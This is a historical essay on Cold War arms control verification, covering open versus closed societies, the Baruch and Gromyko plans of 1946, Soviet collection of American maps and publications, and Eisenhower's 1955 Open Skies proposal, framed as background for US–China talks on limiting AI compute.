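# Open and closed societies in Cold War arms control verification, and what they suggest for US–China talks on AI computing

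## Open and closed societies and the problem of checking arms limits

Arms control is the attempt by rival states to agree on limits to the weapons they hold or the ways they use them. From 1946 until the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over such limits, above all on nuclear weapons, and much of their argument was about how each side could check that the other was complying. Soviet officials could learn a great deal about American forces from newspapers, congressional hearings and maps, while American officials could learn little about Soviet forces unless they spied or Moscow let inspectors in. A similar imbalance may matter for proposals that the United States and China limit compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models and the amount of calculation they perform.

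### Why a limit needs checking

A state that accepts an arms limit gives up weapons it could have had, and it ends up worse off than before if its rival signs and then cheats. Some treaties still work without checking. Robert Perry wrote in *The Faces of Verification* (1977) that this can happen when the signatories trust each other, or when a violation would be so obvious or matter so little that nobody needs to look for it. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency defended the 1972 ban on biological weapons on roughly the last of these grounds. It conceded that the ban would be hard for outsiders to verify, particularly in relatively closed societies, but it thought the weapons were of doubtful military use.

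Nobody in Washington thought that about nuclear missiles or trusted Moscow. Perry, who worked at the Rand Corporation, explained that evasion becomes more attractive as the reward grows, the chance of getting caught shrinks and the likely penalty falls. Checking is supposed to make evasion less attractive and to warn the honest party early enough to respond.

Monitoring is collecting information about what a state does, and verification is judging from that information whether the state is keeping an agreement. For example, a satellite may photograph new construction at a missile field, and officials then decide whether the construction breaks a treaty. They can disagree even when looking at the same picture. *Verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divided the process into gathering data, processing them into usable form, analysing them,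 and deciding whether the event was a violation. The last step often requires information from other sources, because a single photograph or seismic record is seldom enough to decide.

SIPRI also asked to whom a state demonstrates its compliance. For the Soviet Union, this could have meant the American president or the American Senate, and evidence that satisfied one might not have satisfied the other.

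### What a state publishes, what others can collect, and what it agrees to show

A government can learn about a rival by reading what the rival publishes, collecting information without the rival's consent, or looking at what the rival agrees to show. Published sources include budgets, parliamentary debates, technical journals and the press. Collection without consent includes the use of agents, intercepted radio traffic and national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and sensors when it uses them to check an agreement without entering the other's territory. A state can also agree to make declarations, which formally report what it holds and where, and to allow on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit places on its territory. Declarations and inspections work best together because inspectors can compare what they find with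 what the state declared.

In law, espionage is the part of intelligence work that breaks accepted rules of international conduct, while national technical means are legitimate under the treaties that name them. SIPRI warned against making too much of this distinction. Almost any device that can check a treaty also collects other information, and information from spies can help expose a violation. This overlap gives rise to what later writers call the transparency–security trade-off, in which access sufficient to prove compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit.

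How much a government needs from inspectors depends on how much it can learn without them, which depends partly on whether the other society is open or closed. An open society here means a state whose press, legislature, courts and firms publish much about its affairs, including military ones. A closed society controls publication and movement, so outsiders learn little without its consent. The difference is one of degree. The United States hid its atomic bomb project from its own public during the Second World War. When a senator later suggested that Americans might not want communists inspecting their defence plants, William Colby, a former head of the CIA, agreed that the aircraft maker Lockheed would not like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshop. The Soviet press, meanwhile, printed its government's disarmament proposals within days.

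On military matters, though, SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, a chapter of the same 1985 study, found almost no information in open Soviet sources, while the United States produced more than even a diligent researcher could read, a good deal of it inaccurate or politically slanted. Jerome Wiesner, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, wrote in his foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960) that the flow of American military information through journals, newspaper leaks and the Congressional Record was "impossible to stem", although US officials regarded much of it as secret.

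The result was one-sided visibility: one state could learn much more about its rival, without consent, than the rival could learn about it.

### The advantage of the closed society

The best-known statement of the point comes from *Cold Dawn* (1973), John Newhouse's history of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the first treaties on nuclear missiles in 1972. Newhouse wrote that the Americans could neither propose nor accept anything they could not verify with reasonably high confidence. He thought the Russians had an easier time. Their detection systems were perhaps as good as the American ones, but they had a major advantage, "that of a closed society competing against an open society". Perry quoted Newhouse in his paper for a conference near London, and the US government released a copy of the paper in 2025.

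Newhouse thought the Soviet aversion to foreign inspectors was genuine and came partly from a passion for secrecy. But he also thought the Soviets had little to gain from direct access to American activities, because the United States concealed so little.

That second remark helps explain how American negotiators could honestly present equal inspections as fair while Soviet negotiators honestly saw them as a bad deal. An inspection is useful to the inspecting state only if it adds to what that state already knows. An agreement that gave each side ten visits to the other's bases would have been equal on paper, but Washington would have learned a great deal from its visits and Moscow rather little, and Moscow would have had to give up secrecy that it valued.

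The record of proposals partly fits this. SIPRI cited a Canadian government compendium in which 20 of 22 American verification proposals included some intrusive measure, such as inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union made only nine proposals, but six of them also included intrusive measures. So the common American complaint that the Soviets had never been willing to discuss inspection was wrong. However, we cannot tell from a count of proposals how many of them either government expected the other to accept.

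Openness was also not the only reason why Americans cared more about verification. A treaty needed two thirds of the US Senate, and senators who disliked an agreement could attack it in public as unverifiable. In Moscow a few people near the top had to be satisfied, and they could settle among themselves how much risk to run. An open society therefore had to produce more evidence as well as having less of it. (The two are related, of course: the same hearings that informed Soviet analysts were the place where senators demanded proof.)

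Soviet officials did worry about verification when American openness could not help them. In the SALT II talks of the 1970s, they expressed great concern about cruise missiles, which could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, a difference satellites could not detect. SIPRI thought the concern was real, though perhaps partly a bargaining tactic. If so, Soviet indifference to inspection depended on how much Moscow could find out by other means.

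### Baruch and Gromyko, June 1946

The dispute over inspection began before there were missiles to count. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission met in New York to find a way to restrict atomic energy to peaceful uses.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his government's plan on 14 June. His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from the raw material onwards, and would license and inspect other atomic activities. Baruch thought this would make inspection simpler. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else running one would be a clear sign of danger, and inspectors would not have to work out the owners' intentions. He also wanted violators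 punished swiftly, with no great power able to veto the punishment, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months.

The order of events mattered most. Bomb manufacture would stop, and the United States would dispose of its existing bombs, only after the system of control had been agreed and was working effectively, with punishments in place. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon needed "more than words to reassure it".

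Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft convention that reversed the order. The text, printed in Potyarkin and Kortunov's *The USSR Proposes Disarmament (1920s-1980s)* (1986), takes up barely two pages. The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, would ban their production and storage, and would destroy all their stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws to punish violators. The draft had no article on inspection, which Gromyko left to a committee. The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) reported in a cable home that evening that the committee would consider ways of policing production, organising control and imposing sanctions.

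Each government proposed a sequence in which the other took the early risk. Under Baruch's plan, one of the Authority's earliest tasks was to obtain complete information on the world's uranium and thorium. If the plan had collapsed at that stage, the United States would still have had its bombs, along with a fair idea of where Soviet uranium lay. If Gromyko's draft had collapsed after three months, the United States would have had no bombs, and no inspector would have been able to say whether the Soviet Union was building one.

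Both sides also had their own reasons for caution. A US Department of Energy history, OSTI's *international control*, explains that American leaders saw Soviet troops as a threat in Europe while their own conventional forces were rapidly demobilising, and would not give up the atomic deterrent without adequate controls. The historian David Holloway traces Soviet policy through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and in the meantime he wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly. Molotov publicly condemned the Baruch plan as a device for preserving that monopoly.

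The cables also show Soviet leaders discovering that "ban first" was hard to defend in public. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that their position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and on 9 November he approved a proposal for special inspection bodies. By June 1947 the Soviet Union was offering an international commission whose inspectors could enter atomic plants, weigh and analyse materials, and carry out special inspections where they suspected a violation. But it presented this offer as an addition to Gromyko's convention, and SIPRI concluded that it still demanded the destruction of weapons before any control began.

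By then Baruch's plan had failed. The commission had endorsed it at the end of 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council. It is doubtful that a cleverer sequence of steps could have saved it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

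### The bear and the bearskin

The argument over whether inspection or disarmament should come first outlasted the American nuclear monopoly, so it is hard to dismiss as just a tactic of 1946. Perry found that the United States insisted on some form of on-site inspection in all its arms talks with the Soviet Union from 1946 to 1970. The Soviet Union usually replied that any inspection before general and complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage.

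Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet ambassador at the nuclear test ban talks of the late 1950s, illustrated this reasoning with an analogy. He said the delegates were like people arguing about how to preserve the skin of a bear that was still alive in the woods. They would debate whether to refrigerate the skin or pack it in mothballs, and then which brand of mothballs to buy.

SIPRI suggested how an American delegate might have replied. If nobody knows whether any method of verification will work, an agreement to disarm may come to nothing, so it is prudent to find out first. The Soviet side could answer that once both sides have an agreement, they will want to keep it and will settle for the best method available, whereas a search for the perfect method can go on for ever. SIPRI thought this answer had some force, but it holds only if both sides do want to keep the agreement, which a distrustful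 state cannot assume. Some agreements in principle are also worthless because they cannot be carried out. Two governments could agree to invent an anti-gravity machine, which would greatly benefit both, and then find the details insurmountable. Most American negotiators thought general and complete disarmament was about as practicable.

The Soviet fear of espionage also had a basis, even if Soviet diplomats exploited it. One agency can use a photograph of a missile site to check compliance, and another can use it to target the site. A state loses little when inspectors learn where its destroyed missiles stood, but it may lose a good deal if it still has the missiles and has fewer than its rival.

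In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a joint statement of principles for disarmament, but their disagreement over inspection immediately resurfaced in a narrower form. John McCloy, the American negotiator, insisted that inspectors must be able to confirm the reductions and also check that the forces each side kept did not exceed the agreed levels. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, replied that his government favoured the strictest control over disarmament but was resolutely opposed to control over armaments. For McCloy, watching a hundred bombers being scrapped proved little unless somebody could also count the bombers that remained. Zorin was prepared to let inspectors watch the scrapping, but the Soviet Union had kept its airfields hidden, and American planners would have wanted to know about them with or without a treaty.

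## 1945–1957: What the Soviet Union could learn from open American sources

Soviet officials could usually find an American airfield by buying a map. American officials complained about this throughout the early Cold War, and a standard argument in the debate over inspection was that Moscow already had information Washington could get only by treaty. Shearer, a US Air Force colonel, was still making this argument in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (1985). He listed congressional hearings, the magazine *Aviation Week*, Defense Department annual reports and public speeches as sources the Soviets could use to check American compliance. Declassified papers from the 1940s and 1950s suggest that the argument was largely right about numbers and places but largely wrong about how American weapons worked.

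### Books, journals and technical reports

In August 1945, within days of the atomic bombing of Japan, the US government published the Smyth Report, a history of the project that had built the bombs. The Princeton physicist Henry Smyth wrote it at the request of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. Becker assessed the report in *Comparative Survey of Soviet and US Access to Published Information*, a secret article written for the CIA's in-house journal in 1957. He judged that the report could help an expert avoid expensive dead ends in atomic research, and he mentioned positive evidence that the Soviets had used it in setting up their own programme. He thought the United States had probably also given away too much by publishing most of its wartime radar research in a series of volumes between 1947 and 1950.

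Most of what Moscow collected was more ordinary. The Four Continent Book Corporation, a New York firm registered as an agent of a Soviet principal, bought American publications and sent them to the Soviet Union. According to the FBI's *Soviet Intelligence Targets in the United States 1946-1953*, the firm received 16,329 book orders from Moscow in 1949, 11,390 in 1950 and 11,931 in the first eleven months of 1951. It was then placing orders worth about $250,000 a year, and it subscribed to nearly every non-fiction magazine in the country. When some publishers refused to supply it, it bought their books through other dealers. In March 1948 it asked for the third part of a government guide to the Alaskan coast, which the government had not yet printed.

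Soviet buyers also wanted equipment. An American manufacturer of voltmeters looked through its sales in February 1948 and found that the Soviet Union had bought 369 of its smaller instruments in about two years, while American laboratories had bought 104. (Such orders gave something away too, since they suggested that somebody in the Soviet Union was fitting out a great many laboratories.)

According to Becker, an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow screened more than 10,000 foreign scientific and technical titles, 80 per cent of them from American and British sources, and sent abstracts and bulletins to some 10,000 individuals and organisations. The institute could work quickly. On 30 January 1956, *Aviation Week* carried material on the computers in SAGE, the American radar warning system, and ten days later a Soviet bulletin printed an illustrated article in Russian based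 on it.

Becker thought that trade and scientific periodicals alone could keep Soviet analysts fairly well informed about American guided missiles. He cited unclassified Soviet articles that listed the missiles' types, characteristics, manufacturers and production sites. Moscow could learn from a single National Science Foundation report how the US government divided its research effort. Becker even believed that Soviet readers could work out from the American press what American intelligence thought of Soviet forces.

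It is harder to establish how much the Soviet Union benefited from this. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, complained in July 1955 that many heads of ministries and research institutes underestimated foreign science, and that some institutes had spent considerable time and money creating what the foreign press had already described. Becker cited one clear gain, a cheap way to raise rubber production by 20 per cent, which the Soviet Union adopted shortly after an American publication described it. But much of the evidence from both agencies concerns what Soviet buyers acquired, and acquiring journals does not show that the Soviet Union built better missiles as a result.

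### Maps and aerial photographs

Maps and photographs worried American officials more, because a bomber crew could use them. In June 1954 two interdepartmental security committees, one under J. Edgar Hoover of the FBI, sent the National Security Council a secret report on the subject. The report, which is in CIA's *List of Reports and Memosjune Recommending Certain Restrictive Measures* (1954), gave several pages of examples, most from the previous year.

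On 5 April 1954 an officer from the Soviet military attaché's office bought 29 aerial photographs of Boston and five of Newport, Rhode Island. Colleagues had already bought 15 of Minneapolis and St Paul. Embassy staff bought every published topographical map of the area around Washington and then asked about Michigan, Illinois and Kentucky. Lieutenant Colonel Leonid Pivnev, an assistant air attaché, gave a Washington photographer a false name, said he represented a private firm, and paid $400 in advance towards a $700 set of aerial photographs of New York City.

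The Soviet Union could buy technical reports cheaply. In four months of 1953, the Soviet naval attaché's office ordered 156 documents from the Library of Congress, on subjects such as armour plate, explosives and supersonic wind tunnels. It paid $397.75 by personal cheque, or about $2.55 a document.

Some orders failed. Eight firms declined to supply aerial views of Philadelphia, and a trip through Texas produced aerial maps of Dallas and Fort Worth but no photograph of Carswell Air Force Base. Some successful purchases, such as a set of films about Niagara Falls and other scenic places, can hardly have mattered. Hoover wanted tighter controls, so he had good reason to make the list long.

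Still, this was probably the clearest case of one-sided visibility in the period. To aim a missile at a distant city, planners need to know exactly where the city is. Becker was frustrated that the United States spent so much time and money finding fragments of such data about the Soviet Union, while Soviet officials could buy large-scale American maps that would fix the position of the main targets. The committees found that American diplomats in the Soviet bloc could not openly buy anything comparable. Aerial photographs of the United States were already on sale when Eisenhower offered them to Moscow in his 1955 Open Skies proposal.

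The State Department doubted that the maps mattered as much as Hoover's committees thought. It pointed out that a bomber pilot carrying a thermonuclear weapon no longer had to find a particular factory, only the general area.

### The Office of Strategic Information

Hoover's committees wanted to bar Soviet officials from acquiring such material and to make them request government documents through a central office. They did not propose stopping publication, because they thought the scale of censorship required would be unworkable in peacetime. The State Department objected to the ban. It expected Moscow to retaliate against American diplomats, whose own collecting the department valued. It also thought Soviet agents and sympathisers would order the same maps through third parties, so the ban would be "little more than a serious inconvenience".

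The committees and the State Department could agree on voluntary restraint. From 1950 the Commerce Department had run a service that advised businesses on whether to release technical information, but it had ended in June 1953 for lack of money. The committees recommended reviving it, and the State Department supported the recommendation.

In early November 1954 the Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, announced a new Office of Strategic Information. The president had ordered its creation on the recommendation of the National Security Council, according to Physics Today's *Protection of Unclassified Secrets* (1955). The office was to work with business on voluntary efforts to keep technical data from potential enemies, The New York Times' *Federal Curb Put on Technical Data* reported. Its director, R. Karl Honaman, was on loan from Bell Telephone Laboratories, where he was in charge of publication.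 The office asked companies and editors to consider whether material that was not secret might still help a hostile state, and offered guidance to those who were unsure. Weeks said this would not be censorship.

The American Society of Newspaper Editors' freedom of information committee disagreed, and called the office the most serious threat to freedom of information under Eisenhower so far. The committee argued that government help in deciding which non-secret facts to leave out was "a species of censorship" even if the press did not have to follow the government's advice.

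The editors' suspicion soon looked reasonable. TIME's *Storm over Censorship* reported that about two months after the office opened, the Commerce Department, with the office's approval, banned the export of magazines, newspapers and books containing unclassified technical information on 53 product categories, including rubber hose. The restrictions were no longer voluntary, and they applied to information that any American could read at home.

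Congress then created a subcommittee on government information, under Representative John Moss, to investigate the new information policies (Baron 2024, *Secrets and transparency*). The subcommittee urged the government to abolish the office, which closed in 1957 after Congress refused to fund it.

In the same year Becker wrote that a decade of committees had found no practical way to deny publications to the Soviet Union while leaving them available to American scholars and allies. By then the intelligence agencies were putting less effort into keeping American publications from the Soviet Union and more into obtaining Soviet ones. The controls failed partly because American editors and congressmen could attack them in public, which a Soviet editor could not have done.

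### What the United States kept secret

The Smyth Report explained the physics and the industrial effort behind the bomb, but not how to build one. It left out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb to compress plutonium with explosives. Soviet intelligence had to steal that information, and its best source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. In 1946, Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

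Information on rockets was also hard to get. In October 1953 Pivnev wrote to the California Institute of Technology, giving his rank but not his country, and asked for a progress report from its Jet Propulsion Laboratory and a list of the laboratory's other reports. The institute seems to have taken him for an American officer, but it still replied that it had no copies of the report available and that the list was classified.

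The Soviet Union could thus learn from open sources roughly how large an American weapons programme was, who was working on it and where the factories were. Those sources were much less likely to include the measurements and manufacturing methods an engineer would need to copy a weapon. The information was also useful only if Soviet leaders believed it, and in later decades they sometimes did not, for example when the United States said it had given up biological weapons.

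### What the Soviet Union kept secret

American diplomats in Moscow could not travel more than 40 kilometres from the city centre without notifying the Foreign Ministry. In 1954 the Soviet government officially closed about 28 per cent of its territory to them, but about 34 per cent was out of reach because closed cities often blocked the way to open countryside. Until June 1953 the figure had been about 80 per cent. The United States required similar notice from Soviet diplomats but let them go almost anywhere until January 1955, when it began closing areas in return.

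A Soviet circular of February 1954 allowed foreigners to photograph theatres, monuments, parks and stadiums. It banned photographs of nearly everything a military planner would want to see, including armaments, seaports, railway junctions, bridges, power stations, factories and research institutes, as well as any view from an aeroplane. The American embassy still welcomed the circular, because taking any picture had previously been difficult and sometimes dangerous.

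The Soviet Union did not officially acknowledge some places, such as the town of Sarov, which the authorities removed from public maps after they built their nuclear weapons laboratory there. In 1988 the country's chief cartographer, Viktor Yashchenko, admitted that his service had falsified nearly all public maps for about fifty years, misplacing rivers and streets on the orders of the secret police. The published state budget gave a single total for defence, with no breakdown by service or weapon, and Western analysts believed that the government hid much of its arms spending under other headings.

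Yet the Soviet Union also printed a great deal. Becker estimated that 75 to 90 per cent of what the United States knew about the Soviet bloc's economy, science and geography came from open sources. The Library of Congress received 8,250 Soviet items in 1953 and 19,000 in 1956. CIA staff put the 1951 Moscow telephone directory on punched cards and sorted it by address. People on important research projects often lived and worked together for security reasons, so the agency got valuable leads from the list.

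Becker's percentage is weak evidence against one-sided visibility, because it measures the share of American knowledge of the Soviet Union that came from print, not how much remained unknown, and it leaves out military matters. According to Becker, Soviet law classified roughly half of the current scientific and technical papers that bore on defence or new industrial processes, and the national list of publications omitted them. From 1949 to 1954 the Soviet Union withheld the list as well.

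American planners therefore lacked some basic facts. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949. The United States did not reliably know how many long-range bombers Soviet factories were producing or exactly where many of its own targets were. A Soviet planner could look up the equivalent facts about the United States, or at least estimate them well.

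Secrecy also hurt the Soviet Union. Western specialists had long believed it was holding back Soviet research, and in 1956 Premier Bulganin told the Communist Party congress that scientists needed a freer exchange of information.

### Niels Bohr's open letter

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had advised the American bomb project during the war, proposed something close to abolishing the secrecy that had caused so much of the trouble in an open letter to the United Nations dated 9 June 1950. In 1944 he had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about controlling atomic energy before the bomb was ready, and Churchill came away thinking that Bohr ought to be confined. In 1948 he had asked George Marshall, the US Secretary of State, to offer Moscow mutual openness, again without success.

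Bohr reasoned that atomic control could work only if outsiders could see what every country's industry was doing, and that no country would allow this while it distrusted the others. Baruch and Gromyko had each tried to work around this distrust by finding the right order for concessions, but Bohr wanted to remove its cause. His goal was an "open world" in which people and information moved freely between countries, so that each nation could judge the others' intentions for itself. Control of atomic energy would then become one part of a much wider openness.

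Bohr's proposal came at a terrible time. Fuchs had confessed in January, Truman had announced work on a hydrogen bomb a few days later, and war broke out in Korea sixteen days after the date of the letter. But the proposal would probably have failed in a calmer year too, because it asked each government to give up the advantage it valued most. The United States would have lost its lead in weapons technology to a state that had just shown how well it could use stolen designs. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal how few bombs it had and where its bases were, and to admit foreigners and foreign newspapers to a country that Stalin governed partly by keeping them out. The letter also did not explain what a country should do if it opened up and its rival did not.

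### The CIA's assessment of inspection, 1951

The following year, the CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* considered a more limited exchange, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would begin a disarmament agreement by declaring all their forces and weapons, including atomic weapons, and letting inspectors check the declarations in phases. The paper assessed which side would learn more.

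The CIA expected the balance of benefit from inspection to shift as the phases went on. A well-designed opening phase would probably favour Washington, because the Soviet Union could already see much more of the United States than the United States could see of it. Later phases would come closer to laboratories and production lines, where the United States had a technological lead to protect. The CIA saw a growing danger that Soviet inspectors would gain more there than American ones.

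The agency therefore recommended starting with the least sensitive information and excluding research, manufacturing processes and the details of new weapons. Inspectors would be as free as possible to verify the numbers, types and sizes of weapons, but should not examine their specifications or performance. Both countries would take each step simultaneously. The agency admitted that these limits would also reduce what Americans learned about the Soviet Union, and it thought the arrangement would be extremely difficult to carry out.

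*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes another passage in which the agency applied the transparency–security trade-off to the United States itself, saying that more thorough inspections would put American secrets at greater risk. This qualifies Newhouse's later view that the Soviets stood to gain little from inspectors. Soviet inspectors would have learned little from counting American bombers, but they might have found a visit to the bomber factory very useful.

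The paper also gives some support to the Soviet complaint that inspection was a cover for espionage. The CIA said it was convinced that Moscow would enter any such agreement in bad faith and try to exploit it, but the agency was itself looking for an order of inspections that would give the United States the more valuable information first.

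## 1955–1957: The Open Skies proposal and the Soviet refusal

The CIA's 1951 paper had treated inspection as the first stage of a disarmament agreement. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union something like that stage on its own, in a proposal that became known as Open Skies. Each country would give the other a full account of its military establishments and let the other's aircraft photograph its territory, but neither would have to give up any weapons. American officials expected to learn more from this than the Soviet Union would, and Soviet leaders dismissed the proposal as espionage.

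### The Soviet plan of 10 May 1955

The Soviet Union had already put its own disarmament plan before the United Nations on 10 May 1955, the day the United States, Britain and France invited it to a summit in Geneva. According to *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Condit 1992), the parties would complete one round of reductions in 1956 and another in 1957. The United States, the Soviet Union and China could each keep between 1 and 1.5 million troops, and Britain and France 650,000 each. Control officials would watch major ports, railway junctions, airfields and highways from fixed posts, and have unimpeded access at all times to whatever the agreement controlled. An army preparing to attack has to move through such places, so the posts would give some warning.

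Boulden (1990) judged in *Open Skies* that the plan moved considerably towards Western ideas about inspection. Washington still found it unacceptable because it left enforcement to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and required American, British and French troops to leave Germany.

American policy was under review. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant on disarmament, reported to the National Security Council on 26 May that nobody could find every nuclear weapon a country had hidden, so nobody could verify total nuclear disarmament. He wanted to stop proposing it, freeze forces at existing levels and use inspection mainly to warn of surprise attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained, among other things, that Stassen was assuming the Soviet Union would accept military inferiority. Eisenhower also saw this difficulty. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion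 at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records his remark that a member of the Soviet General Staff would be "pretty worried" about American B-36 bombers.

On 30 June the president's advisers were still divided. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned that effective inspection would mean vast policing and spying systems on both sides. Eisenhower put off a decision and asked for more study.

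### From the Quantico panel to Geneva

Meanwhile Nelson Rockefeller, another special assistant to the president, had gathered a panel of experts, chaired by the economist Walt Rostow, at the Quantico marine base in Virginia to come up with proposals for Eisenhower to make at the summit. The panel believed that the United States led in most kinds of military power but might lose much of that lead within five years. It therefore wanted proposals that would test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament. If Moscow failed the test, the United States could begin a large military programme to stay ahead.

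Max Millikan, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested mutual aerial inspection, an idea he had heard at an arms control meeting in Cambridge. The panel's report of 10 June recommended that the two sides agree to inspect each other's military installations and weapons, but set no arms limits until they had learned whether such inspection worked. It also recommended a convention letting aircraft of any nationality fly over any country for peaceful purposes, after checks at control points.

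The report had critics inside the government. Charles Taquey (1955), in *Critique of the Quantico Papers*, pointed out that the panel claimed to argue from strength while forecasting Soviet superiority by 1960. He thought it beneath the president's dignity to make "proposals which we know the enemy will reject", and he doubted that technical subjects like inspection and overflights would capture the public imagination. Lieutenant Colonel Corso (1955), in *Report of the Quantico Vulnerabilities Panel*, wrote that the panel's unrealistic proposals mostly cancelled out its good suggestions.

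John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, objected to Rockefeller's role as much as to the idea. Dulles (1955), in *Memorandum of a Conversation*, recorded telling Rockefeller on 12 July that he gravely questioned whether the president should be getting such advice from outside the State Department. Boulden adds that Dulles was unsure of the proposal and feared that the United States might offer something for its immediate effect and regret it later.

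Rockefeller spent the days before the offer in Paris, where he won over Radford and Robert Anderson, the Deputy Secretary of Defense. On 19 July the group in Paris recommended the idea to Eisenhower by telegram, and on the evening of 20 July the president met them and his other advisers in Geneva. By then Dulles had come to support the proposal. He liked its drama and substance and saw no risk in it for the United States.

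The advisers agreed to keep the plan from the British, the French and most of their own delegation. In *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*, Dulles (1955) told the acting secretary in Washington that the move must look spontaneous and that nobody should hint at any prior arrangement. He allowed the acting secretary to confide in two or three congressional leaders, but the department told seven. The Joint Chiefs as a body had no formal say until 29 July, eight days after the offer.

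### Eisenhower's offer and Khrushchev's reply

The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* contains the text of Eisenhower's speech on the afternoon of 21 July. He admitted that the United States knew of no inspection method that could confirm with certainty that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons, and said that many past disarmament proposals went further than inspectors could check. He then proposed to the Soviet delegates that the two countries exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments, "from beginning to end", and that each give the other ample facilities to photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. He called this only a beginning.

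Anthony Eden and Edgar Faure, the British and French prime ministers, praised the offer. Eden also proposed that joint teams inspect the forces on both sides of the line dividing Europe, and Faure suggested that states publish their force levels and military budgets and let inspectors check the figures. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, was in the chair and responded politely to all the proposals.

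Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, was less polite when the delegates went to the buffet. *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet* (Bohlen, 1955) described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the plan would merely let both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they already had. He said it would leave armaments as they were and might even allow them to grow. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, agreed with him as a military man. Eisenhower said that Zhukov would surely have given many rubles during the war for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev replied that this was true in wartime.

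According to Eisenhower's memoirs, published eight years later, Khrushchev called the idea a bald espionage plot against the Soviet Union. In Bohlen's memorandum, Khrushchev makes the same charge in milder words.

A week later Eisenhower gave the National Security Council a livelier account, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). By his account, Khrushchev called the offer impractical and mainly propaganda, and asked him to accept the 10 May plan instead. Eisenhower said he would accept the Soviet plan if Moscow accepted his, and Khrushchev left without answering. The next day Khrushchev complained in front of others about people who made proposals knowing they would be refused. When Eisenhower looked him in the eye and said, "Take me up on my proposal," Khrushchev assured him that he had not meant that one.

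### How the exchange would have worked

The offer at Geneva was a few sentences long, and the Joint Chiefs had to work out afterwards what it meant. They defined a blueprint as the complete order of battle of all major land, sea and air forces, plus a list of military plants and installations and their locations. An order of battle shows a country's units, their strength, their commanders and their positions. The United States submitted an outline based on the Chiefs' work to the UN disarmament subcommittee on 30 August.

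Under the outline, the two countries would agree on a schedule and hand over similar kinds of information at the same time. Ground observers stationed with the forces and at key locations would immediately make spot checks. The Joint Chiefs wanted each phase of the exchange verified in full before the next began. To supplement the observers, each country would fly its own aircraft with its own cameras, as often and wherever it liked, but always with a representative of the host country aboard. The outline left entry points, clearance of crews and air traffic control for later negotiation.

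Both sides would hand over their papers at the same time, which avoided the problem in the Baruch and Gromyko plans of one side having to go first. But a simultaneous exchange did not address the difference in what the two sides already knew.

In October the Joint Chiefs completed a much more detailed plan. It began with a trial in which each side would name one long-range bomber base, one ground support air base, one submarine base, one naval base, one army division and one army supply base. Inspectors would visit these places, aircraft would photograph them, and headquarters would compare the reports with what the host had declared. If the trial went well, the two countries would move on to all combat units, then installations, then nuclear storage sites, and later military research centres. Inspectors would see the storage sites and research centres only from outside. The order closely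 resembled the one the CIA had recommended in 1951, and it kept Soviet inspectors away from American laboratories for as long as possible.

The later step alone would have required 35,738 American military inspectors. At Geneva, Eisenhower had told Khrushchev that the Soviet ground posts were impractical because they needed so many people. Within weeks the Joint Chiefs had doubts about their own figure and sent the plan back to their staff with orders to reduce it.

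### What American officials expected to learn

Washington liked the offer because its military advisers agreed that "we would gain more information than would Soviets", as Dulles put it in a telegram he drafted the day before the offer. Radford was enthusiastic. Dulles also wrote that State, Defense and Stassen had considered this type of inspection for some time.

The United States was easier to observe than the Soviet Union, which explains that judgement. Soviet officials could already buy aerial photographs of American cities, so if both countries had opened their skies on the same terms, most of the new information would have been about the Soviet Union.

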